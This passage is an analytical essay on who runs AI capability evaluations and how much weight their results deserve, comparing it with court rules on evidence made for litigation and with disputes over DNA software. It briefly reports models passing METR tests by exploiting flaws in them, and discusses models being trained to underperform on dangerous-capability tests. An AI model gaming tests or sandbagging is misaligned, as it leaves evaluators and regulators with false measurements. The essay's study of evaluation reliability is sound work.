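# Independence and Provenance of Evidence in AI Capability Evaluations

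## What provenance means for an AI evaluation result

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as answer graduate-level science questions, write working software or break into a computer network. Tests of what a system tends to do, such as whether it lies to its users, are not capability evaluations. Developers run capability evaluations on their own models and publish some of the scores at release, usually in a document called a system card. Government institutes, nonprofits and university groups also run them. Customers use the scores to choose a product, and regulators use them to judge whether a product is dangerous.

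Few of these readers saw the test, so they rely on the result's provenance, which is the record of who ran the test, when, for what purpose, with what access and on what terms. Governments and companies have begun to act as if it matters who does the testing. In September 2026 executives of six American technology companies signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Illinois has gone further and will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly third-party audits from 2028, according to the survey of American legislation in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Neither measure shows how much the choice of tester matters, or whether the date and purpose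 of a test matter too.

### How an evaluation yields a number

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement of draft guidance from the American standards institute, divides evaluation into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Each stage involves choices, and the people who make them often differ from one stage to the next.

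Whoever orders an evaluation decides its purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to settle that purpose first because the choice of benchmark, the scoring and the reporting all depend on it (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists three usual purposes: finding out whether a model can do something when testers try hard to get it to, whether its safeguards hold under attack, and how models compare under equal conditions. A test designed for one of these purposes can mislead a reader who is interested in another.

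The next part of a result's provenance is the task set. Most evaluators use an existing benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, so they usually do not know the people who wrote the questions. They still have wide discretion over which benchmark to use. An old one may be so easy that every strong model scores near the top. A public one may have leaked into a model's training data, a problem called contamination, which raises the score without any gain in ability. Even naming the benchmark does not establish which version or portion of it was used. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a project that collects published scores, traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH to accuracy on the advanced portion of MATH-500, a shorter version.

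The developer decides which version of a model the evaluator gets. A product name covers many configurations, which differ in how long the model reasons, which tools it may use and whether filters block dangerous requests. Outside groups test the version the developer gives them before release, and normally the public product after release. The public product's refusals can hide an ability the model has. Outsiders can configure the model freely only if the developer has released its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Kalkar and colleagues want a finding to apply only to the version tested, with a new review whenever the developer updates it.

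The harness is the software that gives a model tools, manages its memory of the task and lets it retry after mistakes. Whoever runs the test picks the harness, though the developer may have a say. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the useful parts available to the model. The company now asks outside evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, and advises them on getting the best performance. This is reasonable because a poor harness understates what a model can do, but it also means the developer's judgement partly shapes a test that readers might assume was entirely the evaluator's work.

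The computing budget matters as much. OpenAI reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget for a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator who pays for the computing can set this limit. Time is also limited, and before release the developer controls how much an evaluator gets. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it received four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model, although OpenAI had agreed to five. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, puts the time often needed at 20 business days or more.

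Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance, including the prompts, tools, extra training and budget used. The International Network warns that evaluators who make little effort will miss abilities the model has, while those who tune their prompts too closely to one test will get a score that does not carry over to other work. To guard against both errors, it recommends that evaluators record each change they make, why they made it and how the score moved.

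Scoring involves judgement, even though a program or another language model often does the marking. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a model by the length of task it can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tests by exploiting flaws in them. When METR discounted those successes, its estimate from the same runs fell to about 6 hours.

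The last step is reporting the results. The developer writes its own system card, which can give little detail about how the scores were produced. An outside evaluator may publish separately if its agreement with the developer allows it. According to Kalkar and colleagues, frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who the evaluators are, who pays, what the public sees and how it is interpreted.

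### Provenance and independence

*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the Web standards body W3C, defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering a piece of data. Because the definition includes influence, the provenance of an evaluation result can include people who never touched the test. The standard also covers delegation, where one party acts for another and the party that gave the order keeps some of the responsibility. In its example, a university department tells a student to put up a web page about the department, and that instruction may matter much more than which student did the work. An evaluation firm that runs a test at a developer's request is in much the same position as the student.

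A good provenance record also includes the reason for the test. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to specify why they developed an evaluation, so readers can judge whether its design suits their own intended use.

Published records contain much less than this. Reuel and colleagues sort scores by whether they came from the developer, an outside party or the two together, relying on the reporters' own description of that relationship. Of nearly 50,000 pairings of a model with a benchmark, 98.2% had a score from only one party. For almost every published score, a reader has no second measurement and must rely on what the record reveals about the source, which is often very little. In 180 pairings where both sides had reported, developers had filled in none of the basic settings that another group would need to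 repeat the test, while outside parties had filled in 16.6% of them on average.

A provenance record should let a reader assess independence, meaning whether the people producing a result are free from the control and interests of the party it concerns. Software engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A 1993 National Academies report described independence as the most misunderstood characteristic of outside software checking. NASA still divides it into three kinds, and a team can have one without the others. Technical independence means the checkers use their own people and methods, managerial independence means they choose what to examine, and financial independence means somebody other than the builder controls their money.

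*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and meaning, and can publish, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing and the access. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. In the paper's opening example, a 2025 exercise by several governments' institutes, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated test data in Kiswahili. They are listed as co-authors, but the published record does not show them running any models. Across twelve African projects and three joint exercises, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the infrastructure it ran on had partial independence at most. The sample is small, and Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues did the grading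 themselves, but the finding gives a reason to treat independence as a matter of degree and to be wary of a report that calls its evaluator "independent" without further detail.

A first-party result comes from the system's developer. A commissioned result comes from an outside evaluator working at the developer's request or under an agreement with the developer. Payment is not required, so an agreement that gives the evaluator free access to an unreleased model is enough. An uncommissioned result comes from an outside evaluator with no such request or agreement.

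Outside review can make these categories harder to tell apart. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research who writes on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. Outsiders generate a fact when they run a hacking test on a model, but when they comment on the reasoning in a developer's risk report, as METR did with an Anthropic report on sabotage, they analyse evidence that may be entirely the developer's. Their review can expose a bad argument, but the developer's numbers are still first-party results.

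Developers present evaluation results in submissions, which are documents meant to justify a decision, such as risk reports, regulatory filings or court exhibits. Courts distinguish the admissibility of evidence, which is whether the judge or jury may consider it at all, from its weight, which is how far it should change their beliefs if they do. A judge can admit a developer's test and still find it barely persuasive. Someone reading a system card has no admissibility rule to apply, so they only need to decide how much weight to give the results.

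### When the result was made and who made it

People who discount a developer's evidence often have two different facts in mind. One is that the result did not exist until someone raised the question it answers, and the other is that the developer produced it or arranged for it. Either fact can be true without the other. Courts have long preferred evidence made before a dispute began, which concerns timing, while most writing on AI evaluators concerns their relationship with the developer. In the table, a regulator asks whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

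| | Developer neither produced nor commissioned it | Developer produced or commissioned it |
|---|---|---|
| **Result existed before the question** | A university group tested the model on hacking tasks for a paper, a year before the regulator asked. | The developer's engineers recorded a hacking score during routine checks, a year before the regulator asked. |
| **Result came after the question** | A nonprofit read about the regulator's inquiry, bought ordinary access and tested the model unasked. | The developer hired a testing firm once the regulator had asked, and filed the firm's report. |

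The university's paper and the hired firm's report are easier to judge because date and source support the same conclusion. The other two are harder. The engineers could not have been shaping their old score for this regulator when they recorded it. But the developer is choosing today which old scores to file, and it may have dozens, so an early date does not rule out selective reporting. The old score may also describe a version of the model that nobody uses any more.

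By contrast, the developer was not involved in the nonprofit's late test. But the nonprofit knew what the argument was about when it designed the test, and it may want a particular answer. A campaigning group or a rival company is independent of the developer but not neutral. However, a late test can use the current model and address the regulator's exact question, which an early test may do only by chance.

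Dates raise a further problem that is specific to tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer that has published the danger thresholds it intends to respect already knows what it will one day have to argue, so it may run a test with that argument in mind even two years before a regulator writes to it. It seems fairer to date the question from when the developer could foresee it, and by that standard few of a developer's own danger tests count as early.

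### Which way the developer's interest points

A developer wants high scores when selling a model, because customers prefer a more capable product, but wants low scores when arguing that the model stays below a danger threshold. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) raises the possibility that somebody could deliberately train a system to underperform on capability tests, and adds that this might happen where developers have an incentive for their systems to look less capable on dangerous tasks. It gives no evidence that any developer has done this.

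A developer need not do anything so drastic to change a score, because most of the choices described above can push it either way. Contamination and exploited flaws in the scoring raise it, while a short budget, a minimal harness or refusals counted as failures lower it. A reader of sales material should therefore look first for faults that inflate a score, and a reader of a safety submission for faults that deflate one. General distrust of developers helps little in either case, because the reader still does not know in which direction to correct the score.

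In its published advice, OpenAI calls avoidable weak elicitation a measurement failure and wants reports to describe a score as a lower bound if performance was still climbing when testing stopped. Evaluators who follow that advice on a dangerous-capability test will tend to get higher scores. This goes against the company's interest in staying below a threshold but serves its interest in looking capable, so the advice alone is not enough to tell which motive is stronger. A high hacking score, for example, is bad news for a developer facing a regulator but may help its sales staff when they talk to a security firm.

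### An invented case

Suppose a developer called Marlow has a new model, Marlow 4. Marlow has promised to add costly safeguards to any model that can break into a defended company network without human help, and it has set the threshold at completing 10 of 20 simulated break-ins. A regulator asks whether Marlow 4 is above the threshold. Marlow's own engineers run the test the following month, and the model completes three of the 20 break-ins. Marlow files a report that says the model is below the threshold and passed the test.

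The model "passed" because it failed at 17 tasks. Marlow is making what safety engineers call an inability argument, which holds that the model will not cause the harm because it cannot do the harmful thing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) lays out a pattern for such an argument about cyberattacks. Its standard of proof is fairly demanding. Developers should document how they tried to draw out the model's abilities, and independent reviewers should see that documentation and transcripts of individual runs.

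Marlow's report gives the score, the name of the benchmark and the token budget. It leaves out how many times the engineers ran the test, what harness they used, how long they spent on elicitation and whether the safety filters were on. In the same month, Marlow's sales staff are advertising Marlow 4 as the best programmer on the market, based on a test with ten times the budget. The reported score of three out of 20 may still be accurate, but the regulator has to ask how likely Marlow would have been to report a pass if the model were in fact above the threshold.

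## How courts treat evidence made for a case

American courts have long faced a problem like the regulator's with Marlow. One side in a dispute offers a scientific result that it produced or paid for after the dispute began, and a judge must decide how to treat it. The best-known answer is Judge Alex Kozinski's 1995 opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, reprinted as Environmental Law Reporter's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995). The case was about birth defects, so any lesson for AI evaluations is an analogy.

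### The Bendectin case

Merrell Dow sold Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, from 1956 until 1983. According to a 1992 ruling in a related case (Justia), the company withdrew the drug although it still had Food and Drug Administration approval. American doctors had prescribed it to about 17.5 million pregnant women. Two children born with incompletely developed limbs sued, blaming the Bendectin their mothers had taken. Schachtman Law's *The First Daubert Motion* (2026) dates the suit to 1984 and the company's request for judgment without a trial to August 1989.

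Nobody knew how such defects arise, and every published study had concluded that Bendectin does not cause them. The children's lawyers offered three groups of experts. The first had reanalysed other people's studies of patients and claimed a statistical link that the original researchers had not reported. The second relied on animal experiments, and the third on the drug's chemical resemblance to other suspected causes of birth defects. The trial court and the Ninth Circuit rejected all of this evidence because the test they then used required scientific evidence to come from a generally accepted technique.

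In 1993 the Supreme Court held that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced that test. Judges now had to decide for themselves whether testimony was scientific knowledge and whether it helped resolve the issue in dispute. The Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone could test the expert's method, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often it gave wrong answers and how widely scientists accepted it. The Court then sent the case back to the lower court.

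Kozinski also thought it "very significant" whether experts were describing research "they have conducted independent of the litigation" or had formed their opinions "expressly for purposes of testifying". Payment alone did not bother him much, since few experts testify for free. He valued findings written up before a lawyer contacted the expert, because the expert had less room to tailor them to a client. Research outside a lawsuit also usually has to satisfy funders and institutions. Only a few scientists are likely to be working on the exact question, which limits a lawyer's options when choosing an agreeable expert.

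None of the children's experts claimed to have studied Bendectin and limb defects before lawyers hired them for this suit or a related one. Kozinski did not reject them for that reason alone, but he required their side to offer "other objective, verifiable evidence" that their method was sound. Peer review and publication could provide it. Otherwise, the experts could explain precisely how they had reached their conclusions and cite an outside source, such as a treatise or a professional body's policy statement, to show that at least a recognised minority of scientists in their field worked that way. They had done neither. After more than a decade of Bendectin lawsuits, they had published none of this work, although one of them had written 125 papers on other subjects.

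In a footnote, Kozinski made an exception for fields such as fingerprint, voice and DNA identification, whose practitioners work largely for the courts. Experts in these fields normally learn their skills mainly for litigation, so Kozinski thought courts should give that fact little weight.

The court rejected most of the experts' testimony because their conclusions were too weak even if their methods were sound, so the independence question did not decide the outcome for them. Kozinski was inclined to let these experts submit more proof of their methods, because they had prepared their statements under the old test. The court rejected only one expert's testimony because of his method. He was the only one willing to swear that Bendectin had caused these children's defects, but he gave no testable account of how he had ruled out other causes.

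California law required the children to show that Bendectin had more likely than not caused their injuries. About one baby in 1,000 has a limb defect without exposure to the drug. If Bendectin had raised the rate to 1.5 in 1,000, it would account for only a third of the cases among exposed children, and any one child's defect would probably have another cause. In general, if the rate among exposed children is R times the background rate, the drug accounts for (R − 1)/R of their cases, which is more than half only when R is greater than 2. None of the experts claimed that Bendectin more than doubled the risk.

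### What Rule 702 says now

In 2000, the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules amended Rule 702 and added Kozinski's question to the official commentary. In an explanatory note, printed with the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the committee listed further factors that courts had found useful and quoted his question first. It repeated his exception for forensic fields and added that no single factor is necessarily decisive. It also observed that rejecting expert testimony had been the exception since 1993.

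Another factor on the list may suit AI evaluations better. A judge can ask whether an expert is being as careful as in "regular professional work outside his paid litigation consulting". This compares two pieces of work by the same person, so the judge does not have to guess at anyone's motives. This factor would count against Marlow, which gave its sales benchmark ten times the computing budget it gave the break-in test.

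Under an amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 that took effect in December 2023, the party offering an expert must show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of reliable methods. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), written by the scholar who prepares the drafting committee's proposals, explains that many judges had been leaving gaps in an expert's data or reasoning for the jury to weigh, even though the rule already made such gaps grounds for exclusion. The amendment did not change how the rule treats independence.

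The rule's text does not mention when research was done or who sponsored it. A judge may still consider independence, but only as a clue to whether the method is reliable. The amendment could indirectly affect a party whose research was made for the case, because a judge who once left the research's flaws to the jury must now rule on them.

### Statements and records made before a dispute

Kozinski remarked that independent research takes place, "so to speak, in the usual course of business". The phrase comes from the much older law of hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker, but they make exceptions for statements made in circumstances that make accuracy more likely.

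Under an old exception to the hearsay rule, English courts would hear what a dead relative had said about births, marriages and descent, provided the statement was made before any dispute about the matter. In the Berkeley Peerage Case of 1811, which turned on whether an earl's son was legitimate, judges advised the House of Lords to refuse statements made after the controversy had begun. Courts thought a relative who spoke before a dispute had little temptation to distort the truth. The American federal rules kept the exception, in Rule 804(b)(4), but dropped the condition about timing. The drafters explained that timing bears more on how much weight a statement deserves than on whether it should be admitted.

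The Supreme Court was stricter about a company's records in Palmer v. Hoffman (1943). Two days after an accident at a railway crossing, the train's engineer gave a statement about it to a railroad official. The engineer died before the trial, and the railroad offered his statement under a federal law that admitted records made in the regular course of business. Companies like the railroad regularly took such statements, but Justice William Douglas held that this was not enough. He reasoned that an accident report is mainly useful in litigation, unlike payrolls and bills of lading, which help a company run a railroad.

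Douglas's distinction can also apply to AI developers. Many of them run the same danger tests before every release, but this routine does not show that anyone in the company relies on the results. If engineers use a score to decide what to train next, the score resembles a payroll, because an error in it would harm the company. A score produced only for a risk report is closer to the engineer's statement.

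The modern rule for business records, Rule 803(6), covers a record made as a regular practice of the business, near the time of the event, from information supplied by someone who knew about it. A judge must still exclude the record if the opponent shows that its source, or the method or circumstances of its preparation, indicate that it is untrustworthy. Preparing a record in anticipation of a lawsuit can be such a circumstance. The opponent bears the burden here, while under Rule 702 the party offering the expert bears it. The difference makes sense if routine business use is already some evidence that a record is accurate, since an expert's opinion has no such support.

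Whether a record is admissible also depends on who offers it. Under the modern rules, the injured man could have used the engineer's statement against the railroad, because hearsay law does not bar a party's own statements, or those of its employees about their work, when an opponent offers them. The same statement would then raise no concern about self-serving evidence.

The Supreme Court went further in Exxon Shipping v. Baker (2008), a case about the punitive damages Exxon owed for the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Exxon wanted to show that juries set such damages unpredictably. Researchers had studied this by giving the same hypothetical case to many mock juries and comparing their awards. The Court cited their book and law-review articles in a footnote but declined to rely on the work because Exxon had helped fund it. Horvitz & Levy's *The Exxon Valdez Decision* (2008) quotes the footnote.

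This refusal was harsher than anything Kozinski had proposed. He would have given the researchers some credit for publishing and asked about their method, which the footnote does not discuss. But the refusal did Exxon little harm, because the Court decided from other data that punitive awards were too erratic and cut the damages from $2.5 billion to about $500 million. The footnote therefore does not show how the justices would have treated the research if nothing else had supported Exxon's point.

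### The argument for a discount

The reasons behind these rulings can be put together as a single argument:

1. A party to a dispute wants a particular answer, and the researchers it pays have a reason to supply it.
2. Researchers who begin after the dispute know which answer that is, while those who began earlier did not.
3. The party can consult several experts, or collect several results, and show the court only the best.
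4. Work done for a lawsuit escapes the checks that funders, colleagues and journals apply to other research.
5. Judges and jurors cannot reliably find the resulting flaws by examining the testimony.

If all of this is true, a court should be more skeptical of a result produced for the case, but critics dispute each step of the argument.

Boden and Ozonoff (2007), in *Litigation-Generated Science*, accept that money gives a hired expert a motive, but deny that this is special to lawsuits. A company's own scientist may have a livelihood at stake rather than a fee, and a drug maker needs favourable trials to win approvals that can be worth billions. They cite studies finding that company-funded drug research tends to reach conclusions that suit the company. Jasanoff (2007), in *Representation and Re-Presentation in Litigation Science*, argues more broadly that intellectual, economic or institutional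 interests drive all scientific claims.

Jasanoff's objection seems too broad to justify dropping the discount on evidence made for a case. A university researcher may badly want a striking result but usually does not care which side wins a particular lawsuit, whereas a hired expert has an interest in reaching one known conclusion. Boden and Ozonoff's narrower claim is harder to answer, because a sponsor who needs a specific result creates the same problem whether or not anyone has sued.

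Boden and Ozonoff object to Kozinski's reliance on dates because a company can commission research before a dispute begins. Suppose a chemical company expects lawsuits in ten years. It pays now for studies to support the claim that the tumours its product causes in animals have no bearing on people, and journals publish them. When the suits arrive, the company's experts can cite research older than the dispute. The people who fall ill did not know they would be plaintiffs, so their research will nearly always come later. Boden and Ozonoff conclude that courts favour whoever could afford to plan ahead if they distrust research done after a dispute begins and treat earlier research as free of conflict.

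The early date is still useful in this example because the company cannot rewrite a published study to fit facts that emerge during the lawsuit, so the study limits what its experts can say. But the date does not rule out that the company had a lawsuit in mind. Similarly, a developer that has published its danger thresholds may have them in mind even when it runs early tests.

Boden and Ozonoff also say they know of no rigorous comparison showing that research made for lawsuits is less reliable than other research. That is a fair criticism of Kozinski, who cited none. But they have no comparison showing that the two are equally reliable, so it remains unclear how much less weight research made for lawsuits should get, if any.

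The philosopher Susan Haack distinguishes two meanings of "litigation-driven" research: research prompted by a lawsuit, and research designed to support one side. She argues that the second kind is inherently less likely to be reliable, but that courts have such trouble identifying it that Kozinski's question helps them less than it seems to. A judge can easily establish when a study began, but it is harder to establish whether the researchers would have accepted the opposite result.

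Kozinski's point about shopping for experts holds even if the researchers are unbiased. If a lawyer consults ten honest experts who disagree and calls the one who helps, the jury still gets a distorted picture. His authority for the practice was a 1991 book by Peter Huber. In *Assessing the Impact of the Daubert Decision* (Olson and Huber, 1995), Huber celebrated the ruling a month after it appeared, while one of the children's lawyers called it "the height of judicial arrogance". Kozinski was worried about partisan evidence but took some of his own from a partisan, though Huber's partisanship does not make him wrong about shopping.

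Insisting on research done before the case does not prevent selection either. Boden and Ozonoff note that sponsors who control publication can submit the studies they like and withhold the rest. Experts can also choose among other people's published findings. Most of the Bendectin experts had run no studies of their own and instead reinterpreted existing work, and Kozinski suggested that the statisticians among them might need to explain why they had used only some of the available data.

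### Cross-examination and peer review

Kozinski thought publication exposed work to checks that a lawsuit did not. Boden and Ozonoff reply that opposing lawyers and their experts examine a study more thoroughly than most journal reviewers do. A reviewer generally assumes that the authors are honest and have described their work accurately, so a cross-examiner, who assumes the opposite, is better placed to catch a study designed to mislead.

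Jasanoff cites the history of DNA evidence in support. American prosecutors used it in hundreds of cases in the 1980s, often claiming it was nearly infallible, before it faced a serious challenge in People v. Castro in 1989. In that case, the experts for the two sides debated the evidence among themselves and found major flaws in how the laboratory had produced it. Reviews by the National Academy of Sciences and years of work on common standards followed.

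The story supports cross-examination, but it also means hundreds of earlier defendants had faced evidence nobody had properly tested. It counts against Kozinski's exception for forensic fields too, since DNA identification was one of his examples. The reporter gives a harsher account in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, writing that he left a 2017 symposium convinced that virtually all the forensic disciplines are subjective and have no established error rate. If a field works mainly for the courts, that explains why its evidence is made for court, but it is no reason to trust the evidence. The same problem arises with forensic software that only its maker has validated.

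Cross-examination also requires an opponent who can get the data and pay to examine it. Gordon Rees' *When Should Data Underlying Scientific Studies Be Discoverable* reports that most courts order extensive disclosure of the data behind studies that litigants fund. A customer reading a system card has no right to the underlying data, and a regulator has that right only where a law grants it. Boden and Ozonoff's main reason for not singling out litigation research is therefore weaker for AI evaluations, where often nobody can cross-examine.

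They also doubt that juries need much protection. They argue that jurors may struggle with epidemiology, but most people understand what it means that a company paid for a study. This is true, but jurors who know who paid have a reason to be careful and still can't tell from that alone how much the payment changed the result.

Jasanoff doubts that judges do much better. She argues that Kozinski relied on an idealised picture of science and that judges have no settled outside standard for sorting good research from bad. She would have judges act as referees before the trial. The parties would agree on what information is missing, which protocol would supply it, who would review the results and what to do if the results were inconclusive. This would deal with tailoring more directly than a rule about dates, because both sides would accept the method before either knew the result. A regulator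 could do the same with Marlow by settling the number of attempts, the harness and the computing budget before anyone ran the test.

### Questions nobody had asked before

A rule that favours earlier research causes problems when no earlier research exists. Boden and Ozonoff give the example of employment discrimination. The best evidence that an employer discriminates is usually a statistical study of its hiring, promotions, dismissals and pay, and hardly anybody would carry out such a study before someone complained. If courts made these studies hard to use, employees could rarely prove their case.

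But the study's provenance also includes the source of its data. The employer kept its payroll and hiring records to run the business, years before the complaint, and neither side's statistician can change them. Only the analysis is new, and the other side can repeat it from the same records. An AI capability test usually offers less protection, because the test itself produces the data. If Marlow runs its break-in test with a poor harness, the regulator has no older records from which to work out the score a better harness would have produced.

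According to Jasanoff, the science a court needs very often does not exist before the dispute. Much of what scientists know about the toxicity of dioxin and the long-term effects of asbestos came from evidence that plaintiffs' experts produced for lawsuits. More than 20 years of litigation research also led to the conclusion that silicone breast implants do not cause immune disorders. These examples show that a court that ignored such research would sometimes have had no scientific evidence to rely on. They do not show that research made for lawsuits is usually right, since Jasanoff chose examples that proved informative.

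### More proof of method

Kozinski's approach allows for these cases because a lack of independence only increases what a party has to show. Earlier research gives the party offering it an initial case for admission, but the opponent can still attack that case by showing that the expert used an unsound method or applied a sound one carelessly.

Boden and Ozonoff agree that courts should be wary of research made for a lawsuit, but they object to a higher barrier for this one conflict of interest. They would rather give the opponent more access to documents and more freedom in cross-examination. They have good reason to worry about exclusion, because a plaintiff has to prove causation and automatically loses without evidence of it, while a defendant can still win without calling an expert. Demanding more proof can have the same effect as exclusion on a plaintiff who cannot afford to provide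 it.

Under Kozinski's approach, the regulator would not reject Marlow's report just because the company's own engineers ran the test after the inquiry began. Marlow would have to supply the details missing from the report and cite an outside standard that supports its engineers' choices. It would not have to prove at that stage that three out of 20 was the right score, since under the 2000 committee note, reliability is a lower standard than correctness.

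Marlow might reply that its engineers had already checked the test and found it sound. Kozinski raised this problem in a footnote to the 1995 opinion, where he asked what a court should infer when only the party's own experts have tested a method, but he did not answer the question.

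## Court disputes over software tested by its own maker

Judges have faced Kozinski's unanswered question in criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a program for analysing DNA. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) examine these cases alongside other disputes about automated systems and argue that whoever controls a system often controls the proof of whether it works.

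TrueAllele analyses samples that contain DNA from several people, such as a swab from a door handle. It estimates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the DNA in the sample would be if the defendant had contributed to it than if an unrelated person had. Nobody can check this ratio directly in a real case, because nobody knows for certain whose DNA is in the sample. Courts therefore depend on validation studies, in which researchers run the program on samples from known people and see how well it does.

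### Chubbs and Pickett

In People v. Superior Court (Chubbs), decided in 2015, a California defendant asked for TrueAllele's source code. The trial judge ordered disclosure, but the state's Court of Appeal overturned the order. It observed that the defence already showed a good understanding of the method, which was described in patents and published articles. It also held that the defence could assess the program's reliability through expert testimony and peer-reviewed validation studies.

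Much of that evidence came from Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, had a financial interest in it, and testified for the prosecution. The court had a point, since an expert can often judge a method from a good description. But a description does not show whether the program carries out the method correctly. To check that, the defence had to rely largely on Perlin himself.

A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view in State v. Pickett (2021). It noted that either Perlin's company Cybergenetics or law enforcement agencies had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies. Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed papers, and the seventh acknowledged his involvement. The court found it circular to use this work to refuse the defence an independent check, because the defence needed the check to find out whether the work was right. Prosecutors also cited rulings from 18 other jurisdictions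 that had admitted TrueAllele evidence. The court called these rulings a "house of cards", since the judges had relied uncritically on the same evidence from the developer.

*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) found much the same pattern in a different list of TrueAllele studies. Perlin co-authored seven of the eight, and he and two of his employees were thanked for their guidance in the eighth. Eight papers by overlapping authors provide less reassurance than eight by independent authors, because one mistaken assumption could run through all of them, though neither count shows that the studies are wrong.

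The Pickett court also had doubts because the version of TrueAllele in the case was newer than every study the prosecution cited. Even an independent study of an older version could have missed an error that programmers introduced later.

Cybergenetics had offered to let the defence's expert read the code, but only at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, with notes taken by hand and an automatic $1 million penalty for breaking the agreement. The court found that these terms made meaningful review impossible and ordered disclosure under a protective order instead.

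### Refusals in 21 of 24 cases

Pickett is an exception. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings with disputes over access to TrueAllele's source code, and courts declined to compel disclosure in 21 of them. The legal test for scientific evidence seems to have made little difference. State courts that ask whether a method is generally accepted refused in 12 of 13 cases. State courts that follow the Supreme Court's 1993 ruling, which tells judges to consider whether anyone can test the method, refused in all three of theirs. In one of those three, Nebraska's Supreme Court held that it could find the program reliable without independent testing of its code.

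Trade secrecy was also an obstacle to disclosure in these cases, and courts had no clear procedure for compelling it from a company that was not a party. Many judges also followed earlier rulings, so their decisions, like Perlin's papers, are not independent of each other. For these reasons, the 21 decisions do not amount to 21 separate findings that the developer's own validation was good enough. The three decisions that did order disclosure are among the more recent, and in each case the defence could point to errors that outsiders had found in comparable software.

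The most important of those errors was in the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner's office had developed. According to Abebe and colleagues, the program was used in more than 1,300 cases between 2011 and 2017. A federal judge ordered the release of its source code in 2016, and an audit found that the program left certain locations on the genome out of its calculation when they carried little information. The published method did not mention this, and no earlier validation study had detected it. Cen and colleagues report that leaving out these locations was later found to make the program overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

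The FST audit is good evidence that a developer's validation can miss a serious flaw, though it does not show that TrueAllele has one. It is also little evidence of bias, since a careful and honest laboratory could have made the same choice and failed to see its effect. The auditors differed from earlier testers both in whom they worked for and in what they could examine, so their success supports wider access at least as much as independence.

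Abebe and colleagues point out that reading a program's source code can expose programming mistakes but reveals little about how often the program gives wrong answers. Measuring that requires running it. They would let the defence choose the samples and the measure of error, so that it could test the program on DNA mixtures like the one in its own case. More than 20 factors affect how well such programs work, including the number of people in the mixture and the amount of DNA, so a developer who picks easy mixtures can report an accurate error rate that has little bearing on a hard case.

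### Validation by people with no stake

In a 2016 report on forensic methods, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House, called for people with no stake in the outcome to conduct or oversee validation studies. It compared this with clinical trials, which a drug company may pay for but independent doctors carry out. For DNA software, the council wanted several groups unconnected with the developers to test each program on a wide range of mixtures and find where it stopped working.

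The National District Attorneys Association angrily accused the council of usurping the role of the courts, and the Justice Department said it would not adopt the council's recommendations on admissibility. The association's complaint is about who should decide whether a jury hears the evidence. It leaves the scientific point unanswered, since a judge making that decision still needs to know how well the program works.

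The developers of STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, gave a more useful reply in 2018, when they published validation results for more than 2,800 mixtures from 31 laboratories. The study largely met the council's demand for a wide range of samples. It did less to establish independence, because the laboratories used STRmix in their own work and the developers helped to write the paper. Still, it is harder for a developer to tailor results from 31 laboratories than results from its own laboratory.

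Independent testing can also fail to settle a dispute. Abebe and colleagues mention a 2016 case in which two leading programs reached different conclusions about the same DNA sample. Even with a flawless independent study of each program, a court might not know which result to accept unless the studies had covered very similar DNA mixtures.

### Tests made by the opposing side

In the cases so far, the party with the software also had the test results, but challengers in copyright suits against AI companies have produced their own. The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, claiming that OpenAI had trained its models on Times articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. OpenAI would not disclose what was in its training data, citing commercial reasons. The Times therefore prompted the model with parts of its articles and recorded replies that repeated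 the text.

OpenAI objected to how the Times had obtained these replies. It told the court in 2024 that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts, used deceptive prompts that broke the company's terms of use, and fed the model portions of the articles it was trying to get the model to reproduce. In OpenAI's view, ordinary customers do not use ChatGPT this way.

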